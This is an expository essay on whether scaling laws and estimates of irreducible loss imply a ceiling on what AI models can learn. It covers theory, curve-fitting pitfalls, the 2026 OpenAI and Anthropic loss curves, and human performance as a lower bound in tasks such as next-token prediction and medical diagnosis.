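A power-law curve can come from a smooth surface as well as from a long list of separate patterns, as Sharma and Kaplan (2020) show in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They suppose that a network reduces its inputs to the d numbers that matter for the task, so that every input is a point in a d-dimensional space. The network then divides this space into small regions and makes a straight-line approximation in each. Halving the width of the regions cuts the removable loss 16-fold but takes 2ᵈ times as many parameters. The loss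 is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters.

When Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to copy randomly generated networks with a known number of inputs, the formula worked well. For language, an exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. They note that 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent, which can be higher if the function has simple structure. The measurement is therefore consistent with the theory, but the theory's prediction is much less precise. Even with 53 dimensions, halving the width of the regions would take about nine quadrillion times as many parameters.

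In this account, the model approximates the same surface more and more finely until the only error left is the data's entropy, so there is no stock of rare patterns to exhaust. But Sharma and Kaplan raise the possibility that the surface, like a pancake, has an extra dimension so thin that only very large models can detect it. Progress could then stall and resume once models are large enough.

Other researchers derive power laws from different assumptions. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) treats training as crossing barriers between one way of solving a problem and the next. If the heights of the barriers follow an exponential distribution, the times needed to cross them follow a power law, with no assumption about how common different patterns are. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites researchers who found power-law scaling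 on data with no explicit power law, such as random walks on a network of points. So Amodei's long tail is one of several explanations for the smooth curves, and we can't choose between them from the curves alone.

### Measuring the tail in language

A better test is to measure the data first and predict the curve from those measurements. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart did this with two statistics. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks with more preceding text. They assume that after n tokens, the uncertainty that more context could still remove is proportional to n^−γ. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. They assume that the correlation between tokens n apart is proportional to n^−β.

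A model can use a distant token only if there is enough training text to distinguish the correlation from chance. Chance fluctuations in a sample of P tokens are about 1/√P, so the useful distance grows as P^(1/2β). Putting this distance into the first formula gives a removable loss proportional to P^(−γ/2β).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Extra text needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
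| TinyStories (short stories by AI models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 136 times |

With no adjustable constants, the predictions matched the learning curves of models that the team trained from scratch. This is the strongest evidence so far that the shape of the curves comes from the data. However, the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because measuring it directly would require counting contexts too long for anyone to count. The test also covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once. The exponent describes how fast a model learns, not the most it can learn, and it may not constrain every learner. On some artificial data with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, an older design, learned faster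 than transformers.

### Hilberg's conjecture

Whether the tail of language ends depends on what happens over much longer distances. The total entropy of a stretch of m characters is

H(m) = h·m + G(m)

Here h is the entropy rate, the uncertainty per character that remains however much earlier text the reader has seen. G(m) is the additional uncertainty that comes from not having seen enough of it yet. If each character depended only on, say, the previous 20, G would stop growing. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg, a German engineer, proposed that for language G keeps growing as a power of m. In that case a reader could always learn more from a longer context. A stronger version of the conjecture sets h to zero. The irreducible loss of language would then be zero, and an ideal reader with an unlimited context could predict the next character almost perfectly.

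Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, tested Hilberg's power law by counting repeated blocks of characters. The word "banana" contains five two-letter blocks (ba, an, na, an, na), of which three are distinct, so it has two repeats. In random text, repeats soon disappear as the blocks get longer, but in *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of almost 600,000 characters, she found repeats close to 60 characters long. She used such counts to estimate how entropy grows with block length in sets of 100 books. She then compared the power law with a slower form of growth, as a power of the logarithm of block length. The slower form often fitted as well or better. For *The Hermit of Far End*, it accounted for more than 97% of the variation, compared with 90% to 96% for the power law.

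The difference affects how hard further progress will be. Going from 1,000 characters to a million multiplies the square root of m by about 32 and the square of its logarithm by only 4. But both forms grow without limit, so neither result suggests that patterns run out.

Tanaka-Ishii's method can't reveal much about rare patterns either. It uses versions of entropy that give extra weight to frequent blocks, and it doesn't try to separate h·m from G(m), because the blocks are too short. She describes it as an open question whether h is above zero. She also found that entropy grows differently in texts by GPT models than in human texts, and that the difference varies with model size. That may mean the models had not yet learned how novels reuse material over long stretches, although the way a model's words are selected also affects how much it repeats itself.

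### Patterns the data lack

Even if the world's patterns never ran out, a model could learn only those that appear often enough in its training data. In the k^−1.5 example, a model that needs 10 examples to learn a pattern could learn only the 1,100 or so most common patterns from a million cases, leaving 2.3% of cases uncovered however large the model was. More data would fix this where they exist, so it is estimation error and not a ceiling. But some events have happened only a few times, and people never wrote down most of what happens. A text corpus also has rare patterns of its own, such as surnames, typing errors and page layouts, so a model can keep improving at text for a long time without learning much more about anything else.

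But there can be far fewer patterns than rare cases. Michaud and colleagues give the example of continuing "2534 + 7261 =". Almost every sum of two long numbers is rare, and Hutter's memorizing learner would have to see each one. A model that learns to add can do them all with one skill. If much of the world's variety comes from new combinations of a few rules, the number of patterns could be small even where new cases never run out.

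The last part of the tail may also be too rare to matter. Patterns beyond the 10,000th account for 0.8% of cases in the example, and many users would never notice them. Whether they matter depends on the task. Training loss weights a pattern by how often it appears in text, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. A rare drug interaction therefore adds almost nothing to the average loss, but a doctor would want a model to know about it.

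### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, made a more general case that the world is inexhaustible. Their big world hypothesis is that for many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent, the system that learns and acts in it. The agent can't observe everything relevant or store the right response to every situation, so it has to rely on approximations. Because it can't hold one solution that works everywhere, it does better to keep learning and to forget what it no longer needs. Sutton had built the same assumption into *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research program for agents in "a vastly more complex world". On this view, an agent in practice reaches the limit of its own capacity well before any ceiling set by the world.

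*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns the hypothesis into a testable property of how the lowest error achievable by any agent of a given capacity falls as capacity grows. In a big world there should be "no diminishing returns", which the paper links to the power laws of neural networks. The phrase is misleading because absolute gains do shrink under a power law, where each doubling of capacity cuts the error by the same fraction. In the earlier example, the first hundredfold increase beyond 100 patterns gains 6.9 percentage points and the next gains 0.7.

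Another argument, from logic, is that the world must be larger than any agent can fully model. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the theory of AI, points out that an agent is part of its environment. A fully detailed model of the environment would have to include every detail of the agent, so it would be as large as the whole agent before it covered anything else. This rules out a complete model of the world, but few tasks need one. For example, a program that receives both of the clerk's coins needs only a single XOR to reach its ceiling, however big the world is.

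A big world doesn't imply a high ceiling on learning, either. Anything an agent can't observe is noise to it, so if its inputs stay fixed, a larger world can add entropy as well as patterns to learn.

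## Extrapolating training curves to the irreducible loss

Nobody can calculate the entropy of real text or code, but researchers can try to estimate it from the way a training curve bends. They train a series of models with more and more computing power, C, and fit the losses to a scaling law:

L = E + A·C^−α

The term A·C^−α is the removable loss, where A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as computing power C grows. With unlimited computing power, only E is left, so researchers interpret E as the entropy of the data.

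Interpreting E as the irreducible loss assumes that the models would eventually learn every pattern in the data. It also assumes that the formula holds for models far larger than any in the fit, which nobody can check in advance. If either assumption is wrong, the fit still produces a value for E that looks just like a correct one.

### Three points on a curve

Suppose three models have losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2, and each used ten times as much computing power as the one before. The first drop is 0.5 and the second is 0.3. Under the formula, each drop is a fixed fraction of the previous one, in this case 60%. The next drop would be 0.18, the one after that 0.108, and all future drops add up to 0.3 × 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 0.45. Subtracting this from 2.2 gives an E of 1.75.

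The estimate depends heavily on the third loss:

| Third loss | Second drop as a share of the first | Forecast for the next model | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.22 | 56% | 2.06 | 1.86 |
| 2.20 | 60% | 2.02 | 1.75 |
| 2.18 | 64% | 1.98 | 1.61 |
| 2.083 | 83% | 1.74 | about 0 |

Changing the third loss by less than 1% moves E by 0.11 to 0.14, and a third loss about 5% lower would imply no irreducible loss. The same changes of less than 1% move the forecast for the next model by only about 0.04. So a scaling law can be very useful for planning the next model and still be a poor guide to where improvement ends.

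Real fits use dozens or hundreds of models, so random errors partly cancel out. But adding more models of the same sizes can't correct a formula with the wrong shape. Two formulas can agree closely over the range of the data and differ widely beyond it.

### Estimates from 2020 to 2024

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the paper that made scaling laws famous, left out E. The losses of its language models fell along straight lines on graphs with logarithmic scales, which is what the formula gives when E is zero. Kaplan and his colleagues acknowledged that the lines had to flatten eventually, because language has some entropy.

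They also noticed that two of their lines contradicted each other when extended far enough. The line for computing power fell below the lowest loss that the matching amount of data would allow. The lines crossed at about 1.7 nats per token, for a model with roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. They suggested tentatively that 1.7 nats might be the entropy of a token of language, but warned that the size and computing power at the crossing were uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

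Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues did include a constant, though not for text. For photographs shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, the constant was about 3.1 nats per color value, and for 32 × 32 pixels it was about 2.2, because neighboring pixels in a sharper photograph are more alike and so easier to predict. At 8 × 8, models with a billion parameters came so close to the constant that the researchers called them nearly perfect. The method is most trustworthy in a case like this, where the curve had almost flattened within the range of the data and they hardly had to extrapolate.

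Their mathematics results are less reassuring. Fitting loss against model size gave a constant of 0.28, and fitting it against computing power gave 0.14. Both fits used the same mathematics problems, so at least one of these numbers isn't the entropy.

The best-known estimate for text comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models. They gave the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, a term each:

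L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Two years later Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original losses, so they reconstructed them from a published graph. Their own fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2,085/D^0.37

Hoffmann and colleagues reported margins of error so narrow that, by the replicators' calculation, achieving them would have required more than 600,000 training runs. They probably used fewer than 500. The original team later traced the problem to its fitting program, which had stopped before finding the best values.

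For Chinchilla, the model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats and the corrected one gives 1.97, a difference of less than 2%. But the removable part of the loss falls from 0.25 nats to 0.16, so the estimated room for improvement shrinks by more than a third.

The 1.7 from 2020 and the 1.69 from 2022 measure different quantities, because the two teams used different text and split it into tokens differently. Longer tokens each carry more information, so they give a higher entropy per token even when the text is identical.

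### One set of models, two answers

Changing the formula can matter more than correcting the fit. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 models. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public code. The paper measured their losses on 6.3 million tokens from a company's private codebase, checked for overlap with the training data.

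The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used gave an irreducible loss, E, of 0.219. The other formula, Farseer, lets the benefit of extra data depend on model size, and it gave an irreducible loss of zero. Farseer fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. The researchers then trained three models with more computing power to see which formula predicted their losses better.

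| Parameters | Training tokens | Actual loss | Forecast with E = 0.219 | Forecast with E = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.257 | 0.266 | 0.259 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.254 | 0.262 | 0.253 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.256 |

The formula with the higher E predicted too high a loss all three times. Luo and colleagues conclude that there may be no theoretical ceiling on what scaling can achieve for code.

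That goes well beyond their evidence. The claim is about models of unlimited size, but the largest of the three models had less than twice as many parameters as the largest in the fit. Putting a trillion parameters and unlimited data into the Farseer formula gives a loss of about 0.014, so the model would typically give the actual next token a probability of about 99%. That's hard to believe for human-written code, since people name variables and word comments more or less as they please. The better forecasts are good evidence that 0.219 is too high, but they don't help much in deciding whether the true value is 0.15 or 0.

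A large laboratory could test the two formulas by training a model with 100 billion parameters on the team's full stock of training code, about 0.9 trillion tokens. The first formula gives a loss of 0.24 for this model, and Farseer gives 0.19. A loss below 0.219 would prove that the first formula's E was wrong, because no model can beat the entropy on average. A loss of 0.24 would mean that Farseer had failed, but it wouldn't prove the first formula's E right, because the entropy could still be anywhere below 0.24.

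The same researchers trained all 117 models twice more, replacing 30% and then 70% of the training text with ordinary language. They tested all the models on the same private code, and the curves for the mixed training data flattened sooner. The entropy of the test code was the same, so the choice of training data caused the earlier flattening. Someone who had only the mixed runs could easily have mistaken this flattening for the approach to the irreducible loss.

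### Text, measured by the byte

Measuring loss per byte avoids the problem of tokens having different lengths. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this for 77 public models and 98 small models of their own. They used web text from August 2026 so that the public models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They also fitted the same E to every model family, which makes sense because the entropy is a property of the text and shouldn't vary between families.

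Their central value is 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.46 bits, and they repeated the analysis with values from 0.260 to 0.334 nats. At the central value, no program could compress a megabyte of such text to less than about 57 kilobytes on average. (Claude Shannon's experiments with people guessing letters, published in 1951, gave 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.)

The range is wide relative to the removable loss. For a model with a loss of 0.40 nats per byte, the removable part would be 0.14 nats at one end of the range and 0.07 at the other. The researchers call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results.

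Researchers can also measure some of the removable loss without knowing E. Two models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data make somewhat different predictions. Pooling these predictions gives a lower loss than the two models have on average, and the reduction is part of the removable loss. But mistakes that both models make remain after pooling, so the method gives only a minimum for the removable loss.

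The gain from pooling shrinks as models grow, in proportion to N^−0.08 to N^−0.20 depending on the family. Total removable loss shrinks faster at the central value of E. If both trends continued, pooling would eventually remove more than 100% of the removable loss, which is impossible. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues ran into the same kind of contradiction in 2020, in which two power laws both describe the available models but cannot both hold at larger sizes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted an alternative in which the gain and the shared mistakes each follow a power law, and it fits about as well at current sizes.

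A model's stated confidence doesn't reveal E either. When a model is calibrated, tokens it gives a 70% chance occur 70% of the time, and its loss equals its average uncertainty. But a calibrated model can still miss many patterns that would lower its loss. For example, a program that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated.

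### OpenAI's curve

Companies that build the largest models had long treated their losses as trade secrets. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes modern AI as mostly training a compressor on a very large body of data and then harnessing the resulting intelligence. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a file compresses well when each piece is easy to predict from what came before. He therefore considers progress in loss the key to understanding progress in AI. He admits that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

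The measurements, in nats per token, come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses by date. OpenAI had released figures for 13 models, and the fit left out an unreleased internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token rises by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one.

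During the slow period, some models improved less than the average. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the release, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is much larger, and the internal model is better still.

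At the end of 2025, this curve would have seemed to be approaching its irreducible loss. At METR's fitted rate, loss then fell by about 0.12 nats in the nine months after February 2026, compared with about 0.07 in the more than three years before. Unless the fall is an artifact, at least 0.12 nats were still removable at the end of 2025, and there's no sign in the data that the fall has stopped.

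We don't know how much further the loss can fall, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. We can't estimate it from the published curve, which plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis. Even that graph would mix models trained by different methods, while A and α in the formula apply to one method used at different scales.

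The formula does help rule out steady growth in computing power as the sole cause of a sevenfold speedup. If computing power grew by the same factor every year and nothing else changed, each year's drop would be smaller than the last, as in the example with drops of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18.

### Why the loss fell faster

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, as the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. The curve bends at about the time of Spud, a model from around March 2026 that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use its accumulated computing power for several larger training runs in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three or four months, which would fit into the five or six months that gw estimates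 between Spud and GPT-6.2. The commenter doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

The timing fits the catch-up explanation well, and the explanation doesn't require any change in the research process itself. It implies that loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the delayed ideas and the spare computing power. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki instead thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, the catch-up explanation will look much weaker.

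The other possibility is that the measurement is misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. The blog considers this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI concedes the test sample is small. A small sample is more likely to distort the level of the curve than its bend, because every model is scored on the same code and any unusually difficult files would raise all the losses together.

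Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it's unclear whether the graph corrects for this. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old system and 950 under the new one, and two equally good models each have a total loss of 500 nats on it. The older model scores 0.500 nats per token and the newer one 0.526, so the newer model looks worse. A change like this would have hidden some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerated the speedup. It wouldn't explain why loss fell so much from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 unless the tokens changed again.

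Neither explanation supports the idea that pretraining had reached its end in 2025. If OpenAI was catching up, the flat stretch reflected what the company was doing at the time. If the tokens explain it, part of the stretch only appeared flat.

### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 study, published the company's own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) presents pretraining loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss falls over time on Anthropic's graph, as it does on OpenAI's.

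The record begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three models that Anthropic hasn't released, from August, September and November 2026. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors. It also scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on the company's overall measure of capability. This is some evidence against an explanation specific to OpenAI, since Anthropic didn't have OpenAI's backlog, but it is limited because the drop appears at only one model.

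The two companies' numbers can't be compared directly. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, differences in tokens, data and training methods change the score. An apparent lead could therefore come from the choice of test text alone.

机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and another of the 2020 study's researchers, said people tend to overestimate how much computation Anthropic's models require. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less.

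A company that improves its models without ever-larger training runs is moving from one curve to another, each with its own A and α. A fit to models trained by one method can show roughly what loss that method is approaching, but the next method may reach that loss with a tenth of the computation, or reach a lower one. The entropy is the same for all methods as long as the test text stays the same. But the E fitted to one method also includes whatever that method would never learn, and the size of this part shows only when a better method arrives.

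### Equal loss, unequal ability

Models with similar pretraining losses can differ in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and engineers reward the attempts that succeed.

Pretraining loss can't reflect the effects of that stage. As Kaplan explains, it measures how well the raw model compresses text, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and the later stages as letting it access and apply that knowledge. Reinforcement learning can also add information. When a program checks whether the model's code runs correctly, the pretraining text may never have contained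 the result.

Reasoning models such as o3 also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Doing the same helped the small models that predicted the cellular automaton rule 54, once they had enough computing power.

Over the past three years, loss and ability at OpenAI have changed at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, about when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Anthropic's models had a similar speedup only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests this was because large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later.

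OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat during its 2024 speedup, but in 2026 loss fell sharply while the capability indexes stayed on trend. METR offered a possible reason in a December 5 research note, which it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a benchmark score also depends on what a model can do with a long answer.

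The measured rate of progress also depends on the test. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. But one of the four measures in its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* showed no speedup. That measure used unusual machine learning tasks in which models have no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. The researchers suggest that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on work under such tight restrictions.

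A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers, even when each question has only two possible answers. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on every question. It's always correct if it picks the likelier answer, and its loss is 0.51 nats. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. It's correct only 90% of the time, but its loss is 0.10 nats because it's much more confident when it's right.

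Loss and ability tend to improve together over long periods. Lorica notes that falling losses have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks real-world performance. But nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other. When OpenAI published its graph, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). So even if we knew the exact value of E for OpenAI's code, we still wouldn't know what a model that reached it could do.

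## Human performance as a lower bound

Comparisons with people don't require converting loss into ability, because they can use the tasks themselves, such as diagnosing a patient. Amodei's instinct that no ceiling lies below human level rests on a comparison of this kind. In steps, the argument is:

1. People reach some score on a task, using some set of inputs.
2. People are physical systems that learn.
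3. No system with those inputs can score above the ceiling.
4. So the ceiling is at least as high as the human score.

It follows from the definition that the ceiling is at least as high as the human score. To conclude that a machine, and not just some system, could reach that score, we must also assume that a computer could in principle carry out whatever calculations a brain does. Most AI researchers take this assumption for granted, though a few philosophers and physicists dispute it.

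The argument works with anyone's score, so the best person's score gives the highest lower bound, provided that person can repeat it. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but the ceiling on expected accuracy is still 50%.

### Equal inputs, unequal preparation

Real comparisons often break the condition that the inputs are the same. A doctor sees the patient, hears the cough and can ask another question, while a program may receive only the written notes. In the coin task, a person who sees both coins scores 95% against the clerk's answers. That puts no floor under a program that receives only coin A, whose ceiling is 50%. (Forecasting contests come closer to equal inputs, since people and programs answer the same questions from public information.)

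Humans and models also differ in their prior training. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, estimate that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12. Meta's Llama 3 model trained on about 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. But word counts leave out the 12 years the child has spent looking at things, picking them up and dropping them. They also leave out evolution, which shaped the child's brain over hundreds of millions of years and acted as an earlier round of training.

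None of this lowers the ceiling, because the definition allows any design and any training, so an engineer could in principle build in whatever evolution built in. It does weaken a stronger claim that people often read into the argument, that a machine could learn the same skill from text. Someone who can tell from a photograph that a stack of boxes is about to fall is drawing on years of handling objects. Human performance is a lower bound on what a program could achieve given the same photograph, but training on text about boxes may not be enough to reach it.

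Human performance on a task also doesn't show that any particular training method will reach it. A person who knows the XOR rule scores 95% on the coin task, while a system that can only weight the coins and add them up stays at 72.5% however long it trains. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei described some ways that progress could stop before models reached human level. Good text could run out, since much of the internet is repetitive or exists only to attract search engines. Or models could stop improving "for a reason we don't understand". He said he would bet against most such limits, but they can't be ruled out on the basis of human ability alone.

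### Predicting text

Human performance can be far below the best possible, even at something people do every day. A widely cited claim that people were much better than GPT-3 at predicting text, with a perplexity of 12 against 20.5, relied on a human figure that nobody had measured. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain.) Researchers had collected people's ratings of how human various sentences looked, fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models, and extended the curve far beyond them to get the 12.

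For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had sixty people read passages from web pages and guess each next token. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

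Tokens are an odd unit for people, and the gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. They also ran a second game, in which players gave odds on which of two tokens was the real one. People again did worse than small models, but this is weaker evidence than the first game because some players found the scoring confusing and most people are bad at stating probabilities.

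The same people still wrote more coherent prose than the models of the time. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A predictor also benefits from knowing an enormous number of facts.

The gap has since grown, and it is now a nuisance for psychologists who study reading. People read predictable words faster, so researchers used language models to estimate how predictable each word was. Better models gave better estimates of reading times until about 2022, when the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to the models' better memory. A model can probably predict that Elvis Presley's birthplace is Tupelo, or predict a minor character's name from thousands of words earlier, but many readers can do neither. Some of the apparent randomness in text therefore only reflects what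 readers don't know or remember, so human surprise is a poor measure of entropy.

### Signals doctors had not noticed

Medical images gave some of the earliest evidence that familiar data could contain information no expert was using. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen man's photograph had a 97% chance of getting a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would give 50%. Experts had not thought that these photographs showed a person's sex.

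The same photographs contained much less information about other traits. The networks' estimates of age were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 for always guessing the average age. For body mass index, the error was 3.3 points, barely better than the 3.6 from guessing the average. The AUC for smoking was 0.71. So the ceiling can vary a lot between questions, even when the input is the same photograph.

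Seven years later, *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) used the same network design and reported AUCs of about 0.95 for sex and 0.69 for smoking. These results may be so similar to the earlier ones because the photographs contain little more information about sex or smoking, or because the shared design has the same weaknesses in both studies.

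A more troubling result is that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which clinical experts can't do. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained such networks and then checked whether they were relying on something simple, such as body size or diseases more common in one group.

| Input | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.95–0.99 |
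| Chest X-ray from a different dataset than the one used in training | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-ray with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Diseases found on the X-ray | 0.57–0.61 |
| Body mass index | 0.52–0.55 |

None of the simple explanations came close to explaining the networks' accuracy, and the networks still predicted race from cropped and degraded images. They also scored high on images from other hospitals, so they probably had not just learned the quirks of one hospital's machines. The researchers were worried because a network trained only to detect disease also learned enough to predict race, with an AUC of 0.86. Such a system could treat patients differently by race without any radiologist being able to tell from the image.

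These results show that experts can score near chance on tasks where the ceiling is near perfect, but people might still be able to learn those tasks. The human scores come from people who had never practiced. Radiologists, for example, have no reason to guess a patient's race from an X-ray, and nobody tells them whether they guessed right.

### Diagnosis

Diagnosis is a harder test because doctors practice it for their whole careers. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of such a test on October 22, the day they were published in *Science*. The company's system, MAI-DxO, organizes how a language model works through a case. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The doctor or program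 chooses which questions to ask, which medical tests to order, and when to commit to a diagnosis.

MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians who could consult textbooks and online references found it in 36%, and physicians without those resources found it in 22%. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

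The earlier version reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the 2026 figures, the ratio is close to four only for physicians working from memory, and it falls to 2.3 for physicians with references. Access to books raised the physicians' accuracy by fourteen points, and the model's training had in effect included many of those books.

The physicians also worked alone, while hospitals often give their hardest cases to several specialists. The journal could use these cases because doctors had eventually diagnosed them, so the treating teams, with more time and the patient in front of them, presumably did far better than 36%. The simulation can't show whether patients would do better, either. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but hasn't given a start date.

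The system's score of 83% replaces 36% as the highest known lower bound on what a lone diagnostician can achieve in these simulations. The remaining 17% is harder to explain. Surprisingly, the system did no better on typical cases than on very hard ones. One possible reason is that an ordinary emergency visit can end without a firm diagnosis. The official answer is then doubtful, and no system could match it every time.

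Other recent studies mostly agree. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1, already an old model by then. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, and such models are most promising as a second opinion early in a patient's care, when doctors have little information. But a model can be above human level on one part of a job and not on another. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions a doctor should consider along the way.

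### Go and mathematics

Amodei's example of a machine surpassing people was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. He told Fridman that it began with no ability to play and rose above human level by playing against itself, with no examples of human games. Go involves no chance or hidden information, so its rules contain everything there is to learn about it. The program could generate as many games as its computers had time for and use the rules to determine who won each one.

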